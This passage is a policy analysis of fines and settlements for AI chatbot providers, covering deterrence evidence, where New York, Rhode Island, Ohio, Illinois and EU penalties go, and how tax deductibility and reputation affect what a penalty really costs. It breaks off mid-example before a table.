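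A cap based on turnover may not match the harm, because a company's revenue can have little to do with the harm it causes. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, almost all from cloud computing, and runs a small chatbot with 300 young users. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €3.5 billion, or about €11.7 million per child. A start-up with a free app and 10 million young users, but a turnover of only €10 million, would face at most €700,000, or seven cents per child. The start-up could cause thousands of times more harm. Having many users and little revenue is not rare, because many AI products attract huge numbers of users before they earn much money.

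A fine based on revenue also takes a larger share of profit from companies with low margins. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would equal a year and a half of profit for a supermarket chain that keeps 2% of its revenue as profit, and about five weeks for a software company that keeps 30%.

Bentham's argument for fines based on wealth is stronger for people than for companies. A $100 fine hurts a poor driver more than a rich one, because the poor driver may have to go without something important. A company exists to make money for its owners, and a lost dollar reduces their wealth by a dollar whether the company is large or small. One exception is a company so small that a fine might close it, since its managers may take extra care to avoid that risk.

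These problems matter less if the percentage is only a ceiling. Authorities must consider how many people a breach affected, so they should not fine the cloud company €3.5 billion over 300 users. Fines under older European law have been well below the ceiling. In May 2023, Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. This was a record under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, but it was only about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, and the law allowed up to 4%.

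A legislature could instead base the penalty directly on the gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long had a policy that a penalty should at least recover the money a polluter saved by breaking the rules. GAO's *Penalties May Not Recover Economic Benefits* (1991) found that the policy was hard to carry out. In a group of cases with final penalties of about $28 million, the EPA often failed to document its calculations, so GAO could not work out how much the agency should have collected. State and local authorities, which handled more than 70% of environmental enforcement actions, did not regularly recover the savings. GAO also found that some polluters broke the rules repeatedly when nobody penalised them.

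Recovering the gain is not enough to deter a company that might avoid the penalty. If a provider makes $20 million from a violation and has a 10% chance of having to give the money back, it still expects to keep $18 million. To remove that expected profit, the total penalty would have to be $200 million, ten times the gain.

### What happened when regulators imposed fines

Studies of pollution give the best evidence on whether companies behave as the model predicts, because American regulators have recorded violations, inspections and penalties for decades. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses such records for 217 large pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they released into rivers and lakes. The paper matches these reports with enforcement actions by 23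 state and federal authorities, and compares violations before and after each action. It controls for differences between mills and states, and for inspectors' tendency to visit the worst polluters more often.

The authorities imposed only 24 fines, averaging just $48,000, and the largest was $600,000. But in the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Almost all of this drop came from mills that had not been fined. The general effect on mills was a drop of about 64%, and adding the extra effect on the fined mill raised it only to 67%. In the second year, the general effect shrank to about 27%.

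In terms of the model, the fine probably changed the other mills' estimate of *p*. Mills could not know in advance whether their regulator would punish them, so a neighbour's fine was useful information. The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only a further 0.11%. If that relationship held for bigger changes, doubling every fine would reduce violations by about 7%.

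The records contain 423 violations, so the fines averaged about $2,700 per violation, which is not much for a large paper mill. Yet only a little over 2% of the mills were in violation in an average month. Either breaking the limits saved the mills very little, or they had other reasons to obey, such as publicity, a good relationship with the regulator or fear of heavier punishment later.

These results suggest that one early case against a chatbot provider could change the behaviour of others, even with a modest penalty. They are weaker evidence about the size of penalties for very large companies, because none of the fines was above $600,000 and the study could not show what a fine of hundreds of millions would do. The paper mills also reported their own pollution every month, so regulators already knew about the violations and only had to decide whether to punish them. But a regulator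 may never find out what a chatbot told a child in a private conversation.

Higher maximums may also reduce violations. *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford, 2002) found that hazardous-waste violations fell after a rule change raised the maximum penalty. But Shimshack and Ward pointed out that the study had no data on the penalties regulators actually imposed, so it could not separate the effect of the higher maximum from that of changes in enforcement at about the same time.

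Researchers disagree about whether the likelihood or the severity of punishment deters more. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, data on real crimes suggest that likelihood matters more, while laboratory experiments suggest the opposite. In Becker's model, the two matter equally to people who care only about the average result, likelihood matters more to people who like risk, and severity matters more to people who dislike it. A company worried about one ruinous penalty might therefore respond strongly to a higher cap, even if the state rarely wins.

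The pollution studies do not show that large companies are generally harder to deter. In Gray and Shadbegian (2005), *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, but more to other enforcement actions. Stafford's *Rational or Confused Polluters?* found that larger facilities and facilities of companies with several plants were less likely to break hazardous-waste rules. This seems to be partly because the rules were complicated and large companies understood them better. Violations were more common where compliance cost more and less common where inspections were more likely, as the model predicts, but some companies broke the rules because they did not know them. Larger penalties do little to prevent that kind of mistake, except by leading companies to get better legal advice.

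Gray and Shimshack's 2011 review of this research, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concluded that enforcement reduces pollution itself as well as the number of violations. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a later survey that extends to taxes and workplace safety, also concludes that inspections and penalties deter companies, but that deterrence cannot explain all of their behaviour.

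### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centres where some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. The researchers introduced a fine at six centres and used four others as a control group, according to Econlife's *Unintended Consequences From Fines* (2018). They counted late parents for four weeks, then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, less than $3 at the time, and kept it for twelve weeks. The number of late parents more than doubled, and it did not go back down when the researchers removed the fine.

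"A Fine Is a Price" explains the result by the lack of any agreement between the parents and the centres about what would happen if someone was late. Before the fine, parents might have felt that they were imposing on a teacher's kindness, or might have worried because they didn't know how the centre would react. Parents learned from the fine that lateness had a known, low cost. The fine became a price for extra childcare, which many parents were happy to pay. Becker had already described a fine as "the price of an offense", but in his model a higher price can only reduce the number of offences.

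A low flat cap could have a similar effect on a provider. Its lawyers can calculate the most a year of breaking the law will cost, and its managers can budget for it like a licence fee. If the managers previously worried about an unlimited penalty or felt the conduct was wrong, a cap of $5.475 million might make them more willing to break the law.

But the day-care study is limited evidence for this. Parents were dealing with a teacher they saw every day, and their guilt disappeared once they could pay. A company that already decides by calculating costs has less guilt to lose. The fine in Israel was also tiny, and a large penalty with the same structure might have worked. The study does show that a legal maximum can affect behaviour, because people infer from it how seriously the authorities take an offence. That is a reason not to set a very low maximum in a law about suicide.

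### Facebook's $5 billion

The largest American test of a fine against a technology company is the $5 billion civil penalty that the FTC announced against Facebook in July 2019 for breaking a 2012 settlement order. In that settlement, Facebook had agreed not to mislead users about their control over their personal data. The FTC investigated after newspapers reported in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission.

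Facebook's FTC penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, or 33 days' worth, and almost a quarter of its profit that year. Fines at New York's daily cap would have taken more than 900 years to reach the same amount. No flat cap applied to the total because the law allowed about $42,000 for each violation of the order. With tens of millions of users affected, the theoretical maximum was trillions of dollars, so the FTC and Facebook negotiated the amount.

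Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% on the day in July when the press first reported the $5 billion figure, which added about $10 billion to the company's value. The rise does not show that Facebook was better off for having paid, though many commentators took it as proof that the penalty was too small. Share prices react to news that investors did not expect, and Facebook had told investors in April that the penalty could reach $5 billion, so its share price probably already reflected the cost. The rise suggests that investors had feared something worse, such as limits on how Facebook could collect and use data.

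Whether the penalty was large enough depends on Facebook's gain from the violations, not its revenue, and nobody published a reliable estimate of that gain. A $5 billion penalty was enough if Facebook gained $2 billion and expected a 50% chance of escaping a penalty, but not if it gained $10 billion. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that the amount was too small given Facebook's financial gains, and that the settlement left in place the business model that had caused the violations.

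### Costs other than the fine

Defenders of modest penalties can reply that companies fear other consequences more. Shimshack and Ward similarly warned that a fine may cost a company more than the amount it pays, since it can also bring bad publicity and damage a plant's relations with its regulator. On the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica reports, Facebook lost more than $35 billion in market value, about seven times its later penalty, which suggests that a scandal can cost much more than a fine. However, the shares recovered within about two months, and the early fall probably reflected some fear of new regulation as well as of losing users.

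Unlike a fine, an injunction (a court order to stop doing something) takes away future profit. The provider with 10 million young users would lose $20 million a year if a court ordered it to remove the forbidden feature, however low the statutory cap is. But an injunction does not recover profits the company has already made. If the court acts after two years, the provider has earned $40 million and owes at most $10.95 million in daily penalties, so it is still at least $29 million ahead.

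Disgorgement can also take away the earlier profits. The threat of algorithm destruction in New York's 2026 law deters companies only if they believe a court would order it, and courts may hesitate to destroy a product that millions of people use lawfully.

Official warnings are much weaker than court orders. Shimshack and Ward could not detect any effect on violations from 44 formal actions against paper mills that did not involve money, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative orders. A notice does not stop a mill from polluting or cost it anything by itself. The result therefore casts doubt on relying on warning letters, but not on injunctions that force a company to remove a profitable feature.

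Private lawsuits can also make up for a low cap. Like a penalty per child, they cost a company more when it injures more people, if enough of those people sue.

All these payments come from the company, so the managers who chose to break the law may lose nothing. Polinsky and Shavell warned that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible. Facebook's 2019 settlement tried to hold management personally accountable by requiring the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was complying with the FTC's new order. A false certification could lead to civil or criminal penalties for him personally. In May 2023, the FTC alleged that the company had failed to comply fully with that order too, which Meta denied.

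## Where does the money from AI penalties go?

State legislators have copied many of the duties in their chatbot laws from one another, but their rules on where penalty money goes differ. New York's first chatbot law and Rhode Island's reserve the money for suicide prevention, and bills in Ohio and Illinois would send some or all of it to crisis hotlines. New York's second chatbot law, Colorado's law and the EU's AI Act don't reserve the money for such uses, and California's SB 1119 doesn't appear to either. No provider seems to have paid a penalty under any of these laws yet.

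| Law or bill | Stage | Where the penalties go |
|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | In force | The state's suicide prevention fund |
| Rhode Island S 2195 | Signed, in force from January 2027 | "Suicide prevention programs" |
| Ohio HB 524 | In a House committee | The state's 9-8-8 Fund |
| Illinois SB 3384 | Introduced in February 2026 | The state's 9-8-8 fund |
| Illinois SB 316 | Version that left the Senate | 75% to the enforcer and 25% to the state's 9-8-8 fund, then half each from 2032 |
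| New York Article 48 | Signed, in force from January 2027 | No rule |
| California SB 1119 | Signed, most duties from July 2027 | No earmark in the official summary |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Signed, most duties from January 2027 | The state's general fund |
| EU AI Act, national fines | In force in stages | Each country decides |
| EU AI Act, Commission fines | In force | The EU's general budget |

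### New York's suicide prevention fund

Article 47, part of New York's 2025 budget, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. If the attorney general wins a penalty under it, several parties handle the money before anyone spends it.

The payment first goes into the suicide prevention fund, which the state comptroller, the tax commissioner and the Office of Mental Health hold jointly. Legislators must then approve the spending, because New York's constitution forbids payments from any state fund without an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a given sum. After that, the Office of Mental Health chooses who receives the money. The attorney general, who brought the case, has no say over the money and cannot keep any of it.

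The fund's money can go to any work on suicide prevention, education or awareness. The Office of Mental Health could give a grant to a centre that answers calls to 988, the national number for people in a suicidal crisis, but it could also pay for posters, school lessons or training for family doctors. The fund law does not require any of the money to help people who use chatbots.

Article 47 gives crisis lines more work by requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to them. If each call or text cost a centre $80 in staff time, and the referrals led 50,000 more New Yorkers to contact 988 in a year, the centres would need another $4 million that year, even if every provider obeyed the law and paid no penalties.

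The earmark covers "all fees, fines and penalties collected under this article", according to the New York State Senate's text of Article 47. It might not cover the "other remedies" that the attorney general can ask a court for, such as repayment to users. It also would not cover penalties under New York's general consumer protection laws, which the attorney general could use to sue over the same conduct. If a settlement covered several laws, the amount that reaches suicide prevention could depend on how the two sides label the payment.

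Under the New York State Senate's text of the fund law, the Office of Mental Health must report each year on how much the fund paid out, how it chose the recipients, who they were, how much each received and for what purpose. This should make it easy to check whether the money went to suicide prevention. Tracing where the money came from will be harder, because the fund can also take gifts, grants and transfers from other parts of the state budget, and the report only has to cover payments the fund makes.

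The law on the fund does not stop legislators from cutting other spending on suicide prevention. If the state spends $20 million of ordinary tax money on suicide prevention and the fund receives $5 million in penalties, legislators could cut the tax money to $15 million. Total spending would stay at $20 million, and the state would still have obeyed the earmark because all $5 million went to suicide prevention.

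New York's legislators have tried to guard against this in the state's mental illness anti-stigma fund, which the Office of Mental Health also uses. The fund receives donations made on tax returns, revenue from special licence plates, and other state money. FindLaw's *Mental illness anti-stigma fund* includes a clause saying that the tax-return donations do not "authorize the reduction" of other state spending against stigma. The clause does not cover the rest of the fund's money. Even for the donations, the protection is weak, because legislators write a new budget every year and do not need the donations to authorise a cut. Copying the clause into the suicide prevention fund would make a cut more embarrassing but would not prevent one.

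### Rhode Island, Ohio and Illinois

Rhode Island's chatbot bill, introduced in January, is now law, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's June announcement, *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). Legislators took the $15,000 daily maximum from New York but wrote much less about where the money goes. Their only rule on this is a phrase at the end of the penalty clause, "with fines directed to suicide prevention programs".

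The phrase leaves open who will choose the programmes. If a judge can choose them, the court could order the provider to pay a particular charity or hotline. If the money goes to the state treasury first, legislators would probably have to decide how to spend it, and could fund a programme that the state already runs. The law also doesn't require anyone to report where the fines went, although from July 2027 providers must tell the attorney general each year how often their safety protocols were activated, and the attorney general must publish the totals (Rhode Island General Assembly).

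Ohio's HB 524 would ban AI models that encourage users to harm themselves or others, and require the attorney general to deposit any civil penalties in the state's 9-8-8 Fund. That fund pays for overseeing and running Ohio's 988 crisis line system, according to *H.B. 524 Bill Analysis* (Thomas, 2025), written for the legislature's research office. The penalties could therefore pay for crisis support for suicidal users, but not for school programmes or other work that might prevent a crisis.

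The earmark in HB 524 covers only civil penalties. The attorney general could instead end an investigation by accepting a company's written promise to obey the law, and could require the company to reimburse harmed consumers as a condition. The consumers would then get money and the 988 system would get nothing. The bill is still in a House committee, according to the Ohio Senate's *Impose penalties for AI models suggesting harming self or another*. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 524* lists two committee hearings, in November 2025 and February 2026. The bill will lapse when the legislative session ends on 31 December 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

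Two Illinois bills share a name but divide the money differently. Senator Laura Ellman introduced SB 3384, the *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. It copies New York's daily penalty and would send "all moneys collected" to the Statewide 9-8-8 Trust Fund. This wording is broader than New York's "fees, fines and penalties" and might include damages or surrendered profits.

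The Illinois fund also has stronger protection than New York's. Unspent money stays in it at the end of the year, and nobody can transfer the money elsewhere or use it for another purpose. The state's Department of Human Services must spend it on the 988 system, which includes call centres, mobile crisis teams and places where people in crisis can stay briefly. The department must also report deposits and spending each year to state legislators and the Federal Communications Commission, so the public could see how much came in. These rules protect money once it is in the fund, but legislators could still respond to a large penalty by putting in less tax money the following year.

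The other Illinois bill, SB 316 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*), would give most of the money to the enforcers. The version the Senate passed would make a breach an unlawful practice under the state's consumer fraud law and divide any penalty according to who brought the case and when.

| Recipient of a $1 million penalty | Before 2032 | From 2032 |
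|---|---|---|
| Office that brought the case | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| 9-8-8 fund | $250,000 | $500,000 |

If the attorney general sued, the enforcer's share would go into a fund that can pay for any of the attorney general's duties, including enforcing other laws. For example, a penalty for encouraging a teenager to self-harm could pay for a lawsuit about misleading car advertisements. If a county prosecutor sued, the share would go to the county, reserved for the prosecutor's office. Either way, legislators or county officials would still have to approve the spending. The larger share before 2032 would help enforcers pay for early cases, when they have few precedents and must learn how to investigate chatbots.

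### Laws with no earmark

New York's legislators did not repeat the 2025 earmark in Article 48. The enforcement section of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has no rule on where the money goes, so the civil penalties will most likely go into the general fund.

One provider could break both laws at once. Suppose its chatbot has no suicide protocol for 100 days and encourages 1,000 minors to harm themselves. The maximum penalty would be $1.5 million under Article 47 if the court counts by day, and $25 million under Article 48 if it counts by minor. Both penalties concern the same danger, but only the $1.5 million, about 6% of the total, would have to go to suicide prevention.

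California's SB 1119 probably does not create a fund for the proceeds. Its official summary, as reproduced by GovBuddy, covers who can sue but does not mention a fund, and such summaries normally mention any new fund that a bill creates. Prosecutors can often also sue under California's general unfair competition law. State and local governments divide the penalties under that law and must spend them on enforcing consumer protection laws, so this money would pay for future cases, not counselling.

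Colorado's chatbot law relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which sends civil penalties to the general fund. The Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR), part of the state constitution, limits how much revenue Colorado can keep and makes it refund the excess to taxpayers, but damage awards are exempt. In May 2026 the Colorado Legislative Council Staff classified penalties under an earlier version of the chatbot bill as damage awards, so the state could have kept a large penalty under that version even in a year when it had to refund other revenue.

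Legislators writing rules for the most powerful AI models have not earmarked penalties for victims either. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general sue for penalties but does not specify where the money goes. If Congress passed the GUARD Act, any penalties would go to the US Treasury under the general federal rule unless the act included an exception.

In Europe, where the money goes depends on who imposes the fine. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, national law determines where fines imposed by national authorities go. Countries already differ in how they allocate privacy fines. Ireland's regulator passes them to the national treasury, while Italy reserves half for its regulator's inspections, public awareness campaigns and other work.

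Article 101 has no rule about where the European Commission's fines go, so the EU's general law on budgets, the Financial Regulation, applies. The Commission counts a fine as revenue in the EU's general budget only when the company can no longer appeal. The fine then reduces member states' contributions to the budget. If the Commission collected €1.5 billion from a provider, national governments would together pay about €1.5 billion less, and each could spend its saving on anything.

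The AI Act does specify where a third set of fines goes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, can fine those institutions up to €1.5 million for a banned AI practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 100 Administrative Fines on Union Institutions, Bodies, Offices and Agencies* reproduces the rule that this money goes to the EU's general budget. Since that budget pays for most EU institutions, such a fine mostly moves money from one part of the EU to another.

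### Payments to victims

None of these earmarks gives money to the person the chatbot harmed. Some legislators have dealt with that by giving victims a right to sue, as in California's SB 243 and SB 1119. A successful plaintiff receives the award directly, without waiting for a legislature or an agency to spend it. Under the Senate version of Illinois SB 316, penalties go to public bodies and harmed users can also claim their actual losses.

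In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products help people commit crimes. The possible penalties include payments to victims, heavy fines, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in Florida, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

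In April, Uthmeier's office extended its investigation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. Payments to victims are easier to arrange in such a case than in one about missing reminders, because the state knows who died and can identify their families. It is harder to determine whether the chatbot contributed enough to the crime for the company to be liable.

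Nobody had drafted the bill when Uthmeier announced it, so it is unclear how a court would set the payments to victims or where the fines would go. Legislators will not consider it before their regular session begins in March 2027 unless someone calls a special session, according to WUWF (2026).

### What the states have collected

Several of the laws have raised no money yet because their main duties begin in 2027. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and a large case usually takes years.

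New York has had the longest opportunity to collect penalties. Governor Hochul wrote an open letter in November 2025 reminding AI companies that Article 47 was in effect, as WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported. A provider that had broken one of the article's duties every day since then would have owed at most about $5.9 million by early December 2026. There has been no prominent report of the state collecting any penalty under the article. Levy's October 2026 account of state chatbot laws for the Associated Press covers new laws and a lawsuit, but no penalty that a provider has paid.

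A small settlement could have gone unnoticed, so the absence of reports does not prove there have been none. The Office of Mental Health's yearly reports will be better evidence, though they may not separate penalties from the fund's other income. New York's financial year ends on 31 March, so the report on the first full financial year under Article 47 will not appear until after March 2027.

In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. It is the largest recent state case against a chatbot company, and it does not rely on any of the earmarks. If the states win, each state's consumer law will govern its penalties, and if they settle, the agreement may decide where the money goes.

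### Penalties and the cost of a crisis line

New York's 2025 budget included $60 million for 988. If the court counts violations by day, the most one provider could owe in a year under Article 47 is $5.475 million, about 9% of that amount. Covering the full year's funding would take eleven providers, each breaking the law every day and paying the maximum.

The state would probably collect much less. If the chance of paying is 10%, the expected penalty is $547,500, which would cover a little over three days of the service. And the fund could spend all of it on something other than 988.

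Article 48 could raise far more. If a court counted each minor as a separate violation, a provider that exposed 2,400 minors to unsafe features could owe $60 million, as much as the entire 988 budget. But that money isn't earmarked, so it would fund crisis care only if legislators chose to spend it that way.

A hotline needs a steadier source of money than penalties. Illinois partly funds its 988 system with a surcharge on telephone service. If New York charged 25 cents a month on 20 million phone lines, it would raise $60 million a year. Penalties might be better suited to one-off costs, such as new call-centre software or training counsellors to help people who have become attached to a chatbot.

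## Does the destination of the money change what the company does?

A $10 million penalty costs a provider the same amount whether the money goes to a crisis line, the general fund or the attorney general's own budget. The destination doesn't change the expected penalty or the profit from breaking the law, so an earmark adds no deterrence by itself.

This argument assumes that the destination changes nothing else the company cares about. That is roughly true when a court orders a penalty and a statute decides where the money goes. It is less true of a settlement, because the company helps write the terms. In a settlement, the destination can affect the company's tax bill, the total it agrees to pay, its reputation and its position in other lawsuits.

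### Tax deductions

American companies pay a 21% federal tax on their profits, so every $100 a company can deduct saves it $21. Section 162(f) of the Internal Revenue Code bars companies from deducting money they pay to a government, or at its direction, over an actual or suspected violation of the law, except for restitution, remediation and the cost of coming into compliance. Before Congress tightened the rule in 2017, companies could generally deduct any payment to a state in a consumer protection settlement except civil penalties, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Impact of Recent Tax Law Changes on Consumer Protection Settlements* (2021).

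| | Civil penalty | Remediation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $100 million | $100 million |
| Federal tax saved | $0 | $21 million |
| Cost to the company | $100 million | $79 million |

A remediation payment would have to be about $126.6 million to cost the company as much as a $100 million penalty.

The deduction weakens deterrence, but it does not make a violation profitable when the expected payment exceeds the gain, because the company also pays tax on the gain. A provider that makes $100 million from a forbidden feature keeps $79 million after tax. If it then has to pay $100 million, it breaks even if the payment is deductible and loses $21 million if it is not. With a 10% chance of paying, a deductible payment has to be 10 times the gain to remove the expected profit, while a nondeductible penalty needs to be only 7.9 times the gain.

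The Treasury regulation on these deductions, eCFR's *Denial of deduction for certain fines, penalties, and other amounts*, sets two tests. The court order or settlement must identify the payment as restitution, remediation or a cost of compliance, or describe the harm and what the company must do about it. The company must also document that it had to pay the money and that the payment served that purpose. A payment into a segregated fund, which is kept separate from other public money, can qualify even if the company doesn't know who will eventually benefit. The company loses the deduction if the order or agreement sends the money to the government's general account for general enforcement or other discretionary purposes.

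The regulation gives the example of an accounting firm that embezzled money from a bank. The firm can deduct what it repaid to the bank, but not a larger sum that the state seized and used for law enforcement programmes, even though the court order called both sums restitution.

A penalty under New York's Article 47 would almost certainly fail these tests, even though it goes into the suicide prevention fund, so the earmark doesn't change the penalty's after-tax cost. The court would order a civil penalty, which is the standard example of a payment that a company cannot deduct. The amount would depend on how many days the provider broke the law, not on the cost of treating anyone. The fund can also pay for posters and school lessons, so the provider would struggle to show that its money helped restore the people it had harmed.

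Under a settlement, however, the provider could probably deduct all of a $100 million payment into a segregated fund to treat young users whom its chatbot had harmed, if the agreement called the payment remediation. It could not offer to fund a hotline instead of paying a fine and then deduct the cost, because money that a company chooses to pay "in lieu of a fine or penalty" is not deductible. The payment must also be linked to the harm. In another of the regulation's examples, a company suspected of breaking emissions rules cannot deduct the cost of a nature centre that it agreed to build in a local park.

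Amazon's 2025 settlement with the FTC over Prime subscriptions included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to customers. The tax law firm Wood LLP concluded that Amazon could not deduct the penalty but should be able to deduct the refunds. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, that deduction would be worth $315 million.

A much larger example is Meta's August 2026 settlement with more than 50 attorneys general, who accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook young people. Meta will pay between $12.19 billion and $17.21 billion over ten years, according to court papers described in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The states must tell the Internal Revenue Service that at least half of the money is restitution and remediation. If Meta can deduct exactly half, it will save about $1.28 billion in tax on the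 lower total and $1.8 billion on the higher one.

Meta may not get the full deduction. The form the states send to the IRS satisfies neither test, as the National Association of Attorneys General explained, so Meta will need its own evidence. Most of the money will go to states' consumer protection funds (Hughes, 2026, *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts*). If those funds pay for general enforcement, the IRS could refuse the deduction for that part. Meta has a better case for deducting California's share, because the settlement earmarks it for preventing or remedying harm to young people from social media, although the California Attorney General's Office expects the legislature and governor to decide how to spend much of it.

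States do not have to help a company lower its taxes when they settle with it. In a settlement with Google, the states wrote several times that they took no position on what tax the company owed, according to Tax Notes. A state that wants to keep the full deterrent can also insist on labeling the whole payment a penalty in the agreement.

### Bargaining over the total

The tax rule gives both sides a reason to choose the remediation label. Suppose a company is willing to pay a $100 million penalty. If the state relabels the payment as remediation and raises it to $113 million, the company's after-tax cost falls to about $89 million and the state collects $13 million more. The federal government funds both gains by losing almost $24 million in tax. The state would announce a larger payment, but that payment would deter the company less.

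Economists have studied a similar problem in private lawsuits, where some American states have taken a share of the punitive damages that plaintiffs win at trial. Suppose a plaintiff and the company being sued both expect a punitive award of $10 million, and the state would take half. Ignoring legal costs, the plaintiff would accept any settlement above $5 million, and the company would pay anything up to $10 million. If they settle for $7.5 million, both do better than at trial and the state gets nothing. Without the state's share, the plaintiff would have held out for about $10 million.

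*Found Money?* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) models split-award laws, which give the state part of a punitive damages award, and finds that they reduce both the size of settlements and the likelihood of a trial because the two sides "act to cut out the State". Nikitin, Babcock and Landeo point out that the company would pay the same amount at trial with or without such a law, but its expected loss falls because plaintiffs accept less to settle. The model in *Split-Award Tort Reform, Firm's Level of Care, and Litigation Outcomes* (Landeo and Nikitin, 2006) predicts that companies respond by taking less care, which makes accidents more likely. So, in theory, changing only who receives the money can weaken deterrence.

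In a public case the state is the plaintiff, so nobody can exclude it in the same way. But an attorney general whose office gets nothing from an earmarked penalty might accept a smaller penalty in exchange for something else, such as changes to the product.

Companies sometimes agree to pay more in total when the money goes to something they like. Under a policy from EPA (1998), a company settling a case could carry out an environmental project in return for a smaller penalty. The reduction could normally be at most 80% of the project's cost, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Policy Review of SEPs May Have Big Implications*. A company facing a $10 million penalty could spend $5 million on cleaning a river, reduce the penalty by $4 million and pay $11 million in total.

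Such projects were still popular with defendants for nearly thirty years. Companies presumably thought good publicity or a better relationship with the regulator was worth the extra money, or they already wanted to do some of the work. If the company in the example had already planned to spend $3 million on the river, the settlement would add only $8 million to its costs, less than the original penalty. The EPA excluded projects that the law already required, but work that a company had planned voluntarily is harder for a regulator to spot.

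*Supplemental Environmental Projects* (2009) explains that the credit could reach 100% of the cost for some outstanding projects. A company would then pay no more in total than if it had paid the whole penalty, and would get any good publicity at no extra cost.

### Reputation

Payments for popular causes can look like philanthropy. Meta (2026) announced its settlement as a call for TikTok and YouTube "to Join Us in Supporting Teens". It described the agreement as part of its "longstanding efforts" and said states could use the money for youth online safety. In the settlement itself, Meta denied any wrongdoing. The opposing view appeared in the headline of a news report, *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026).

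Meta's shares closed about 1% higher that day, according to an Associated Press story on the website of the Free Speech Center. The settlement ended a trial that had begun the week before, and investors may have expected a worse outcome, as they probably did before Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019. The rise therefore does not show that the announcement improved Meta's reputation.

An earmark can also make a payment more embarrassing than one to the general fund, because a headline about a chatbot company paying for suicide prevention reminds readers of the harm its product allegedly caused. The effect probably depends on who controls the publicity. A provider that pays a penalty into New York's fund cannot choose which services receive the money or put its name on a hotline, so it has little to advertise. A provider that negotiates its own mental health programme could advertise it,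 for example by putting its logo on the website.

Negotiators can limit this effect easily. EPA settlements commonly require a company that publicises its environmental project to state that the project came from an enforcement action. A chatbot settlement could require the same disclosure, or forbid the company from mentioning the payment in its marketing.

Credit for good works plausibly weakens deterrence, but the evidence is mostly examples like Meta's. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare what the public thinks of companies that paid similar sums to different destinations.

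### Other lawsuits

A company that pays a state may still face lawsuits from the people it harmed. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reports in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that individuals and school districts are continuing thousands of cases against Meta. Those plaintiffs generally cannot use the state settlement as evidence that Meta did anything wrong.

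Meta's payments could reduce what it owes some of these plaintiffs, depending on who receives the money. Courts generally try not to compensate anyone twice for the same loss. If a provider has already repaid a family's $240 in subscription fees, a court would normally subtract that sum from a later award for the same fees. A payment to a crisis line does not compensate the family, so it probably wouldn't reduce what the provider owes for the child's $30,000 of treatment.

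School districts are a harder case, because the states may use Meta's money for grants to them. Suppose a district sues Meta for $10 million it spent on extra counsellors, and the state gives it a $2 million grant from the settlement for the same counsellors. Meta could argue that it has already paid a fifth of the claim. American courts often ignore payments from independent sources, such as the victim's own insurer, when they calculate damages, but this money came from Meta, which makes its argument stronger.

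If the court agreed, Meta would owe the district $8 million, and $2 million of the state settlement would have replaced damages Meta otherwise owed instead of adding to its costs. If the state had spent that $2 million on roads, it would not have reduced the district's claim. Spending on repair can therefore weaken deterrence slightly. That is less of a problem if the aim is to make the company pay for the harm exactly once. Legislators who want the penalty to come on top of private damages can write that into the law. An earlier penalty might also persuade a judge or jury to award smaller punitive damages, but that could happen wherever the money went.

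### Payments that grow with sales

How a company pays can matter more than who receives the money. Most of the annual instalments in Meta's teen safety settlement are fixed, and the rest, about $5 billion in total, depend mainly on whether rivals accept similar limits and payments. Meta will not owe more if it gains a user or sells another advertisement, so the settlement is not economically a tax on revenue. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) describes it as one by comparing the payments with Meta's expected revenue over ten years.

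Suppose a provider sells a companion chatbot by subscription. At a monthly price of *P* dollars it attracts 20 − *P* million subscribers, and each one costs $2 a month to serve. Its monthly profit in millions of dollars is

*(P − 2) × (20 − P)*

which is highest at a price of $11. The table compares two ways for a state to collect $8.5 million a month from this provider.

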